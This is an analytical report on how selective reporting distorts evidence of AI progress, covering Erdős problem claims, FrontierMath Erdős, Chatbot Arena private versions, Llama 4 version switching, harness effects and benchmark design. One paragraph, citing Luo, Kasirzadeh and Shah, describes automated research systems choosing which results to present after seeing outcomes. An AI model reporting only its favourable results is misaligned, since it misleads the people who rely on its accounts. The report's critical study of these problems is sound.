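| Solutions the agent worked out itself, new or not | 8 of 700 | 1.1% |
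| Apparently new solutions, complete or partial | 4 of 700 | 0.6% |
| Apparently new solutions of some wider interest | 1 of 700 | 0.1% |

*From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, since the 13 include solutions that the agent merely located, and nobody has confirmed that all 700 problems were open. For a forecaster, 8 out of 700 may be the most useful figure, because a rediscovered proof can show what the model is able to work out just as well as a new one can. The team read through Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied the four rediscovered solutions directly, but could not rule out that the model had absorbed them during training, which the paper calls "subconscious plagiarism".

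Any of these rates could be too low, because the team had too few experts to grade the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, and some of those may have been right. The rates could also be too high. Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty" and find it plausible that other people had found all the apparently new solutions years ago but hadn't thought them worth publishing.

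They learned this caution from their own count. They once counted nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell as the team, and then outside experts, found earlier solutions, and it fell again after the paper was public. (*From Solvers to Research* still gives five new and eight old, apparently from an earlier version.) None of the reductions came from a mathematical error, so a Lean proof, which can establish that a solution is valid but not that it is new, would not have prevented them.

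The team also waited until it had finished checking before it released anything, but others didn't. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to problem 333 briefly drew attention on social media, until Feng and colleagues pointed out that the literature already contained one. The answer to problem 397, which Aletheia and other systems found, turned out to resemble a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

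Problem 281 is less clear-cut. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao called the AI's solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. Somebody later found an earlier solution, but the AI's argument was different, so the result was still good evidence that the model could find a proof.

Much of the apparent progress on Erdős problems comes from finding forgotten solutions. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which GPT-5 located solutions that the site had missed. In the following months, according to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly through such literature searches. These searches can save mathematicians from working on problems that were solved decades ago, but they provide little evidence about whether the model can prove anything.

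Success rates look much higher on problems that suit the tool. In November 2025, Tao and three co-authors published a study of 67 problems on which they had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs to search for mathematical constructions. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it for several. In most of these problems, a better construction gets a better score, so the system could improve its constructions step by step. Matching a record on such a problem is also less demanding than settling a conjecture. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom cite a proof-search agent that tried 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Those nine statements came from seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously settled.

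### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

FrontierMath Erdős was designed to meet most of Tao's complaints by fixing the denominator, the set of problems to be attempted, before anyone ran a model. Bloom started from the 652 open problems on his site and kept only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. The resulting 68 conjectures come from 65 numbered problems, since one problem supplies three conjectures and another supplies two. Epoch AI reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August 2026.

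A model has to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so it can succeed even if the conjecture is false. Fifty of the Lean statements came from an existing public library. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the given statement, without adding an assumption or redefining a term to make the problem trivial. During an attempt, the model has no internet access or human guidance, but it can use a computer algebra system and search the text of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

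These rules address selective reporting, cost, human help and comparison between models. Using open problems guards against contamination but doesn't guarantee that a solution will contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had overlooked.

GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74, about graphs, for $218 in 15 hours, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247 in 16 hours. Its other attempts ran out of budget, as did every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000.

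Astra also solved a third problem during the official run, but Epoch AI didn't count it because the solution went over the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness tracked spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. At Astra's real prices, the solution cost $405. This was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". A company choosing which results to announce would probably have given this one the most prominence.

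Two successes in 68 attempts give only a rough estimate of the underlying success rate. That result is about 13 times as likely if the true rate is 3% than if it is 10%, but only about twice as likely than if it is 1%. A gap of two successes to none would also normally be too small to show that Astra was better than any one of the other models, but Epoch AI's additional attempts strengthen the evidence. Counting the official run, Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four. The other four models each tried both problems once and failed, which would have been very unlikely if they were as reliable on these problems as Astra.

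The extra attempts indicate that Astra's chance of success varies by problem, rather than being 3% on each. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. It made 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures, between two and five on each, and solved none. Astra can solve a couple of the problems almost every time and a few some of the time, but most were out of its reach at these budgets. This fits the version of Tao's estimate in which a small share of the problems is within reach.

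Repeated attempts therefore achieved little. The total cost of more than $220,000 works out to about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems, compared with $10,000 in the official run. This comparison is rough because some of the money went to solving problems 74 and 126 again. The cost of a solution also depended on luck. The six disproofs of problem 74 cost between $47 and $271, averaging about $159, so a developer who quoted only the cheapest would have understated the average by more than two-thirds.

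Epoch AI stresses that "five of 68" is not a benchmark score. It is the total solved after an unplanned number of attempts, whereas "two of 68" is a rate under fixed conditions. Readers can use both figures because Epoch AI published the attempts and costs behind them. Both were soon out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 as solved.

### The file drawer in research papers

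Academic researchers also hold back failures. They call the unpublished studies the *file drawer*, and the literature's resulting tilt towards positive results *publication bias*. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that the file drawer used to make sense because finding someone else's failed experiment took more effort than repeating it. Language models can now search through failures easily, so the essay calls for researchers to publish more of them. AI systems that learn from the published record also inherit its bias.

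Papers about AI have the same problem. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) is a systematic review of work that uses machine learning to solve equations describing fluid flow. It found anecdotal and statistical evidence that negative results were going unpublished or being presented as positive. The second practice, *outcome reporting bias*, includes running several comparisons and publishing the favourable ones. Many papers also compared the new method with a weak version of the old one, which made the new method look better than it was. The size of the bias may differ in other areas of research, but a forecaster who reads only the abstracts of AI papers should expect some of it.

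Failed attempts seldom produce preprints, so a collection of papers mostly leaves them out. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) catalogues preprints that claim AI-assisted progress on open problems. It presents the catalogue as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of problems that AI has solved.

Automated research can add another selection effect. Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah report in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) that AI systems that design, run and write up experiments may choose which results to present after seeing how they turned out. Human researchers do this too, but they try fewer variations and usually know they have done it. An automated system might try hundreds overnight. Unless it keeps a log and somebody reads it, an honest developer could announce the best of many results believing it came from a single attempt.

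### What a 3% success rate is worth

Tao estimated the success rate at one or two percent, but he pointed out in the same post that, with more than 600 problems open, this still amounts to an impressively large set of real contributions. One or two percent of 600 is 6 to 12 problems. Tao added that the median Erdős problem was not yet anywhere within reach.

The September results strengthen his reply. The problems AI had solved by January were mostly the easier ones on the list. Bloom chose his 68 conjectures, about a tenth of the open problems, for their difficulty and interest. So the January and September rates look similar, but the September problems are far harder. He estimates that AI had previously produced three to five solutions of this standard. The official run added two more for roughly $20,000, and the less systematic attempts added another three.

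A perfect score is also the wrong standard for AI. Mathematicians fail at most of the famous problems they try, and they rarely publish their failures either. Nobody knows what share of these 68 conjectures a good mathematician would settle in a year, but it is probably close to zero.

How much a low success rate matters depends largely on how hard it is to recognise a failure. In FrontierMath Erdős, a program rejects wrong proofs with almost no effort, so a user can run 68 attempts and keep the two that work. Aletheia's answers needed human readers, who graded 200 of them to find four new solutions. They then spent longer on searching the literature and working out what the problems meant than on anything else. Feng and colleagues complain that people who claim AI is "accelerating science" cite the cases where AI was quick and leave out the hours that others spend checking its mistakes.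 In his essay, Tao notes that sites such as Bloom's already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs, a substantial number of which no expert has volunteered to check.

Most cognitive work has no automatic checker like Lean. An assistant that gets 3% of hard cases right would be of little use to an engineer or a lawyer who had to redo every case to find the correct ones. A result like Astra's should therefore change forecasts about mathematical research much more than forecasts about AGI.

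## How developers choose benchmarks, model versions and test conditions

A benchmark uses the same tasks for every model, so developers can't report only the tasks their model solved. But a company launching a model decides which benchmarks to mention, which version of the model to test, and what software, tools and time to give it. Any of these decisions can raise a published score without improving the model. Developers can also have good reasons for them, so an outsider who sees only the score will struggle to tell how much of it came from favorable choices.

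### Which benchmarks reach the announcement

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark they found in the launch announcements of 139 AI models that 11 developers released in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. It appeared in only 46.8% of announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

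The announcements of two new models therefore often have few tests in common. Developers also label the same benchmark differently, which makes comparison harder. Only 53.7% of the announcements that cited LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". For 36 of the benchmarks, a developer had helped to create the test it used on its own model, and OpenAI cited ten of its own.

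A forecaster can't tell from this which results the developers withheld. Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that the announcements reflect everything the companies test internally, but they had no access to the rest. There can also be ordinary reasons why only one developer reports a benchmark. The dataset covers models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and a test for one kind of model may not apply to another. A benchmark released in November had few launches left in which to appear. The dataset also excludes model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, so a score missing from the blog post may be in the model card.

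Comparing a developer's list of benchmarks with a rival's helps show what the developer left out. Chan noticed that OpenAI's blog post launching GPT-4o in May 2024 included six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 two months earlier. He wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Anthropic's best model on the other four, but could not show that it had.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much a developer could gain by choosing which benchmarks to publish. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and the gap between them on any one benchmark is random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the six on which its model compares best, that model will on average appear to lead by 1.8 points and win nearly five of the six comparisons. That lead is enough to claim first place, but it is small compared with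 the gains that change AGI forecasts.

A developer can also choose which version of a rival's model to compare its own with. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3 Opus compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. The newer GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan could find scores for both models. He thought this was a small mistake, because Opus seemed slightly better to him in use.

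The choice of benchmarks can also mislead forecasters about the breadth of progress, which matters more for forecasting AGI than one company's lead over another. AGI would have to cover most cognitive work, but the most popular tests lean heavily towards science and mathematics. GPQA Diamond consists entirely of chemistry, physics and biology questions, and mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, which is presented as a test at the frontier of human knowledge. Two other popular tests, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, are explicitly intended to measure progress towards AGI. A launch that reports gains on all four may look like broad progress when much of it comes from a few subjects.

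One defence against selective reporting is to decide before a launch which benchmarks to follow and then look only at those. Some will be missing from the announcement, but a gap does not reliably indicate a hidden failure. The unravelling argument, which would support that inference, holds only for a benchmark that nearly everyone reports, and in 2025 more than half of announcements left out even the most popular one.

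### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51%.

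*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names and publish only the best result. Its sample of votes from January to March 2025 included 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site.

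The gain from picking a winner exists even if all the versions are equally good. Let each have the same true score μ, and let the measured score differ from it by random noise with a standard error of σ, because each version faced different users and prompts. The expected score of the best of *N* is then

$$E[\text{best score}] = \mu + e_N\,\sigma$$

where *e*_*N* is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To see how large it is for 27 versions, write Φ(*x*) for the chance that one draw falls below *x*. The chance that all 27 do is Φ(*x*)²⁷. This equals one half when Φ(*x*) is about 0.975, which happens at *x* = 1.95, so half the time the winner's luck is worth more than 1.95 standard errors. The average is slightly higher than this midpoint, at 2.00, because the winner is occasionally very lucky.

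| Versions tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain if the standard error is 5 points | Gain if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13 | 25 |

The gain grows slowly. Ten versions are worth about one and a half standard errors, and another ninety add only one more.

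Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this was ordinary statistical noise. It was, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 if these are the usual 95% intervals. But a developer that could keep the higher score and discard the lower one would exploit that noise to climb past four competitors with the same model.

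The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. The main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation in which testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, while a summary box in the same paper gives an increase of about 100 points from testing ten. By the formula, the first figure requires measured scores with a standard deviation of 27 points and the second requires 65, so the two figures can't come from the same assumptions. Both spreads are much wider than the noise in the site's scores, so the simulated versions must have differed in quality as well as luck.

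In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical versions gained about 11 points when each received 3,000 votes. That matches the table for a standard error of 5. The figure is plausible, since a rough calculation from the Bradley–Terry model gives a standard error of about 6 points for 3,000 votes between evenly matched models. The same noise would have raised the top score among Meta's 27 versions by about 10 points, or more if each version had received fewer votes. Singh and colleagues did not have access to the private scores.

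*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanied LMArena's reply, also argues that the simulation mixed up two things: luck, and real differences between versions. If some versions are better than others, helping a developer find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. The mathematics supports LMArena here. Suppose that the versions' true scores have a standard deviation τ of 8 points and the noise σ is 6. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 10, and the best of 27 will score 20 points above the average version. The part of this that comes from luck is

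$$e_N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}} \approx 7 \text{ points,}$$

and the other 13 points are real. If the versions had been equally good, luck would have added 12 points. Real differences therefore increase the total gain from choosing but reduce the share of the final score that is false.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes they win, which isn't quite what a forecaster wants to know. Willison points out that voters tend to prefer bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. Singh and colleagues showed how much a developer could gain by catering to the site. They trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, while the copy that got 70% of its data from the site won 49.9%.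 The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the leaderboard. The result still shows that a model can improve a great deal on one test without becoming more capable in general.

Errors caused by luck shrink as new votes come in. If a score is off by 10 points after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will halve the error, while 27,000 more will reduce it to about 1 point. LMArena promised that if it had tested more than ten of a developer's models in parallel, it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after its release. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would require the site to permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. Even without either rule, a forecaster can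 avoid most of the problem by waiting a month before reading the leaderboard.

A 10-point error can change which company is in first place, but it shouldn't change an AGI forecast much. If the leading developers all test about the same number of versions each year, luck adds roughly the same amount to every year's top score and doesn't affect the trend. Luck would affect the trend only if the number of versions grew, and even a jump from one to 27 would add those 10 points only once.

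### One name, several Llamas

The choice of version is more misleading when the version that earned the score isn't the one people can use. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick debuted in second place on Chatbot Arena, and users who tried the model couldn't see why. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article from that spring, reports that Meta had entered a slightly different version from the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". New votes can't correct this error, because they only make the measurement of the wrong model more precise.

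Some critics went further and accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at the company, denied this on X within days of the launch. He said users were reporting uneven quality because the services hosting the model still needed time to get their software right.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit", as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him. He said the team had raised its scores by not using the same model for every benchmark. His account is compatible with Meta's denial. Al-Dahle denied contamination, but a team can keep every test question out of its training data and still select a different model for each benchmark.

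Suppose a developer has five versions of a model, and their true scores on any given benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer reports the best version for each benchmark, the reported scores will be on average about 3.5 points above the average version's. An outside tester given the version used for each benchmark would confirm every score, even though no single version could achieve them all.

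This is worse for AGI forecasts than 10 points of luck. High scores across many tests are much stronger evidence of generality, which AGI requires, if one model produced them all than if several specialised models did, and the table looks the same either way. LeCun didn't specify in his quoted remarks which versions were used for which tests, so forecasters can't use the remarks to correct Llama 4's scores. But the remarks are a reason for forecasters to ask, when a company publishes a long table, whether the same downloadable or purchasable model produced every number.

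### How far the test conditions can move a score

Tests of the same model version on the same benchmark can give different results. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* uses its own and others' measurements to show how much each part of a test affects the results. Some parts make little difference. Epoch AI found that four widely used sets of test software word the instructions differently for GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions. They also differ in *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored between 74% and 80% across different wordings and temperatures, a range no wider than Epoch AI saw when it repeated the test with the same settings.

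The harness affects results much more on tests that require a model to act. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, where models must fix real bugs in software projects, the choice of harness affected the result more than any other part of the set-up.

| What changed | Model and benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and temperature | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80%, no more than chance |
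| Harness | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points |
| Programming interface | OpenAI models on SWE-bench Verified | up to 3 points (OpenAI's figure) |
| Programming interface | MiniMax on tau-bench | 23 points (MiniMax's figure) |
| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond | about 80% to below 40% |

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the chart that the last row comes from. Some hosts cut answers short, returned nothing, or refused requests because there were too many. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, so a score half as high on one company's servers as on another's doesn't mean GLM-4.6 knows half as much science there. Epoch AI doesn't count errors this way in the scores it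 publishes, but did so here to show what can go wrong.

These errors nearly all lower the score, and they affect new models most, just when interest in them is highest. A developer running its own model on its own machines can avoid most of them. So when an outsider gets a lower score than the developer did, the developer may have chosen favorable test conditions or the outsider may have had technical problems. An independent tester can easily disadvantage a model. For example, Epoch AI describes testing OpenAI's models through the older of two programming interfaces, and OpenAI says switching to the newer one can add up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified.

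Faulty test conditions can also raise a score. The Decoder reports that a small model called IQuest-Coder outscored much larger ones on SWE-bench, but a developer then noticed that its test environment included the projects' later history. The model had been reading the fixes that human programmers eventually made. The score attracted a lot of attention in the days before the developer found the fault.

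Developers may also leave out some of a benchmark's tasks. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because it had infrastructure trouble with the rest. If a model scored 70% on those 477 and would have failed all 23 of the others, its score on the full set would be just under 67%. That difference could change the ranking of models with similar scores, but it would not matter to a forecast.

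Scores collected in one dataset may still come from different test conditions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines tests that Epoch AI ran itself with results from outside sources, and notes that the outside results generally don't use the same harness for every model. A trend line through such data can rise because models improved, harnesses improved, or both.

### Thirty-two percent or eleven

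In early 2025, OpenAI announced that o3-mini, on its high reasoning setting and with access to Python, solved over 32% of FrontierMath at the first attempt. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, which OpenAI had funded. When Epoch AI tested the same model with its own harness, the model solved 11%.

In the LessWrong post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) silver medallist concludes that he and Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, both over-updated on the 25% FrontierMath score OpenAI reported for o3. The score had alarmed him a few months earlier and had also shocked Glazer, who expected o3 to "crush the IMO". The writer later tried o3-mini, a smaller model, on Hungarian school competition problems, and it did slightly worse than he had done in ninth grade.

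Epoch AI suggested that the gap might be due to a more powerful harness at OpenAI, more computing time, or a different selection of problems. Glazer, who had read the model's working in the high-scoring run, wrote in the comments under the post that it was extremely long, and that the model often contradicted itself, backtracked and corrected errors before settling on an answer. He was fairly sure that the public had no way to get this performance from o3-mini.

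Both figures can therefore be right. The 11% is roughly what an outsider could get from the model in early 2025, and the 32% is what OpenAI could get with far more computing time. A prospective buyer needed the first figure, while an AGI forecaster needed both and the cost of the extra computing, because a result that takes a great deal of computing one year often becomes cheap later. Glazer's expectation was wrong about o3 but only months too early for the field, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, using experimental models that the public couldn't yet use.

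The post gives another reason for the disappointment, which a better harness or other test conditions would not have fixed. FrontierMath problems have short, definite answers so that a computer can mark them, and the writer suspected that such problems reward calculation more than the inventiveness a proof requires.

The computer scientist Reiter (2025) describes a similar case in which the developer's choices look less defensible. Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter concedes that OpenAI's adjustments to the test might be justified, but says they made it meaningless to compare o1's score with those of other systems on the leaderboard. This is less of a problem for a reader who uses the score only to judge how well o1 could repair software.

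### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of small computer games without instructions, which a player has to work out by exploring. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored the model at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models. The higher one came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to a model at any moment. A long game produces more context than a model can hold, so only some of it can be kept. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true only of the higher score. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

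Whether the extra 37 points reflect inflation or ability depends on what the harness did. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A harness that stops a model from forgetting rules it discovered earlier in the game, as the standard harness let it do, is good elicitation because the model worked out the rules itself. A harness with hints about how these particular games tend to work could also produce 99.9%, but it would be supplying part of the answer.

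Further tests would help separate general improvement from fitting to the test. If the same features help Astra with long tasks unlike these games, they are a general improvement, and a forecaster should count them, because AGI, if it arrives, will presumably come with whatever software makes it work best. If the gain disappears on new games that OpenAI's engineers had no chance to prepare for, much of it came from fitting to the test. It would also help to know what each run cost and whether a rival's model gained as much from equally careful software of its own.

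Forecasters can already avoid the most common mistake, which is changing the harness in the middle of a trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. The foundation treats 62.7% as Astra's like-for-like figure, so the gain in six weeks was about 32 points. Using 99.9% would more than double that gain and credit the model with work that the harness did. It would also be a mistake to treat 62.7% as the limit of what Astra can do, because the foundation's own test had already shown that it can do more.

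Epoch AI draws the same distinction for software tests. It recommends comparing models with a standard harness, even a simple one. Finding out what the best systems can do requires using the developers' leading products, which makes the results harder to reproduce and compare. Epoch AI also warns that customising a harness for each model risks improving only the test score.

### Do published scores hold up?

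Developers have many ways to raise a score, so their published figures might be well above independent ones. Epoch AI checked this for GPQA Diamond by taking the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and comparing its own result with the published one.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
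| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant. Even for Llama 4 Maverick, the model at the centre of the dispute over Chatbot Arena, the difference was no more than 3 points. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare, and reports no sign that developers inflated their scores by asking each question many times and taking the most common answer. This is the best direct evidence against the view that companies' benchmark scores are mostly marketing.

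The comparison can rule out large inflation but not small inflation. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, it would detect an error in a published score only if the score were off by about 4 to 6 points, so a developer that reported the best of several runs could easily escape notice. That threshold may also be too high. GPQA Diamond has few questions, and much of the standard error comes from which ones were included. The developers used the same questions, so this source of error affects both scores alike and shouldn't be counted when judging the difference between them.

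Any estimate of how developers behave must also exclude Mistral's score, because the company hadn't published one and Epoch AI used a figure from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers did report are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If the errors were independent, the standard error of that average would be about 1 point, so the true inflation could be zero or as much as 3 points. If each reported score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be higher 6% of the time. These results are only weak evidence that developers report slightly inflated scores.

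A larger reservation about Epoch AI's comparison is that GPQA Diamond gives a developer very few choices. The model reads a question and picks one of four answers, with no tools and no long session to manage. The test is also old by the field's standards, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls it "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models have almost no room left to improve. The gaps of 21 points for o3-mini and 37 points for Astra arose on tests where the model could work for a long time and the harness determined how it worked. Epoch AI's comparison supports taking a company's score on a multiple-choice exam almost at face value. It provides little evidence about scores on long tasks, which now carry more weight in forecasts because they look more like work.

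## How tests are built, corrected and retired

Forecasters would see a selected picture of AI progress even if every developer published every score, because test designers choose the tasks. They look for tasks that current models fail and that a computer can mark cheaply, and they replace a test once models have solved nearly all of it.

### Steady progress that looks like a jump

Some designers openly select for difficulty. Those behind Humanity's Last Exam and HellaSwag, an older language test, tried candidate problems on the best models of the day and removed the ones the models could solve. Kwa, West and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that this biases comparisons between models and people, since the problems target the models' weaknesses. Other designers do much the same less formally, because a test that every model passes can't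 show which model is better.

To see how this affects a trend, let *a* be a model's ability and *d* a test's difficulty, both on the same scale, and suppose that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Suppose that a model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty, and that the best model's ability rises by 2 units every year. In year 0, designers build a new test whose difficulty is 4 units above the best model's ability, when an older test's difficulty is 4 units below it.

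| Year | Score on the new test | Gain since the year before | Score on the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | | 98.2% |
| 1 | 12% | 10 points | 99.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 38 points | almost 100% |
| 3 | 88% | 38 points | almost 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 10 points | almost 100% |

Ability rises by the same amount every year, but scores on the new test rise slowly in the first year, jump 76 points over the next two, and then slow down. Someone who saw only these scores could easily mistake the jump for a breakthrough and the slowdown for a limit of the technology. Scores on the old test rise by less than 2 points over the whole period. Around year 4 the designers retire the new test and build a harder one, so a chart of popular benchmarks shows a series of steep climbs.

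A forecaster can undo the distortion by converting each score back to ability with *a* − *d* = ln(score / (1 − score)), which rises by 2 a year in this example. The conversion becomes unreliable for scores near 100%. On a test of 43 problems, going from 41 correct answers to 42 adds 0.7 to *a* − *d*, or four months of progress, and a perfect score gives no finite value. Real tests also differ in how steeply their scores climb, because scores rise more gradually on a test with a wide mix of easy and hard tasks.

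The curve affects when progress appears, but it can't create progress where there was none. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the six models it tested each solved less than 2% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% on Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI had added later. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, found it difficult to see how anyone could still build a durable benchmark. He thought this was unlikely to be purely a measurement artefact, because practical uses of AI were also growing quickly.

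A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long forecast. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can predict scores for the AI systems of 2035 because nobody has built tests hard enough to challenge them.

### Tasks a computer can mark

Marking thousands of attempts by hand is slow and expensive, so designers prefer tasks with a definite answer or a program that can check the result. Much paid work doesn't fit this description. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks in real workplaces often depend on other tasks and other people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

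This filter also favours the tasks that developers can most easily train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A program that scores a benchmark can also assign those rewards. Developers can train on other questions of the same kind, so holding out the benchmark's own questions doesn't prevent this. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises this point about one of the best-known measures of AI progress, whose tasks could all be scored automatically. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, likewise found that newer training methods produced the most striking results where answers are easy to verify.

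A new test's scores start low because its builders choose tasks that models fail, and the scores then rise faster than ability at other work because the tasks are also chosen to be easy to mark. If ability rose by 2 points a year on checkable work and by 1 point a year on everything else, models would take two years to reach 50% on a test of checkable work set 4 points above their current ability, and four years on an equally hard test of other work. A forecaster who saw only the test of checkable work would expect AGI too soon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this "a sort of selection bias" in AI benchmarks.

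The size of the bias is unclear. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer software tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the model worked. At a given task length, models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is some evidence that selecting tasks a program can mark raises scores without speeding up the trend. But a program marked even the messiest of these tasks, so the result may not hold for work that no program can mark.

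### What broken questions do to a score

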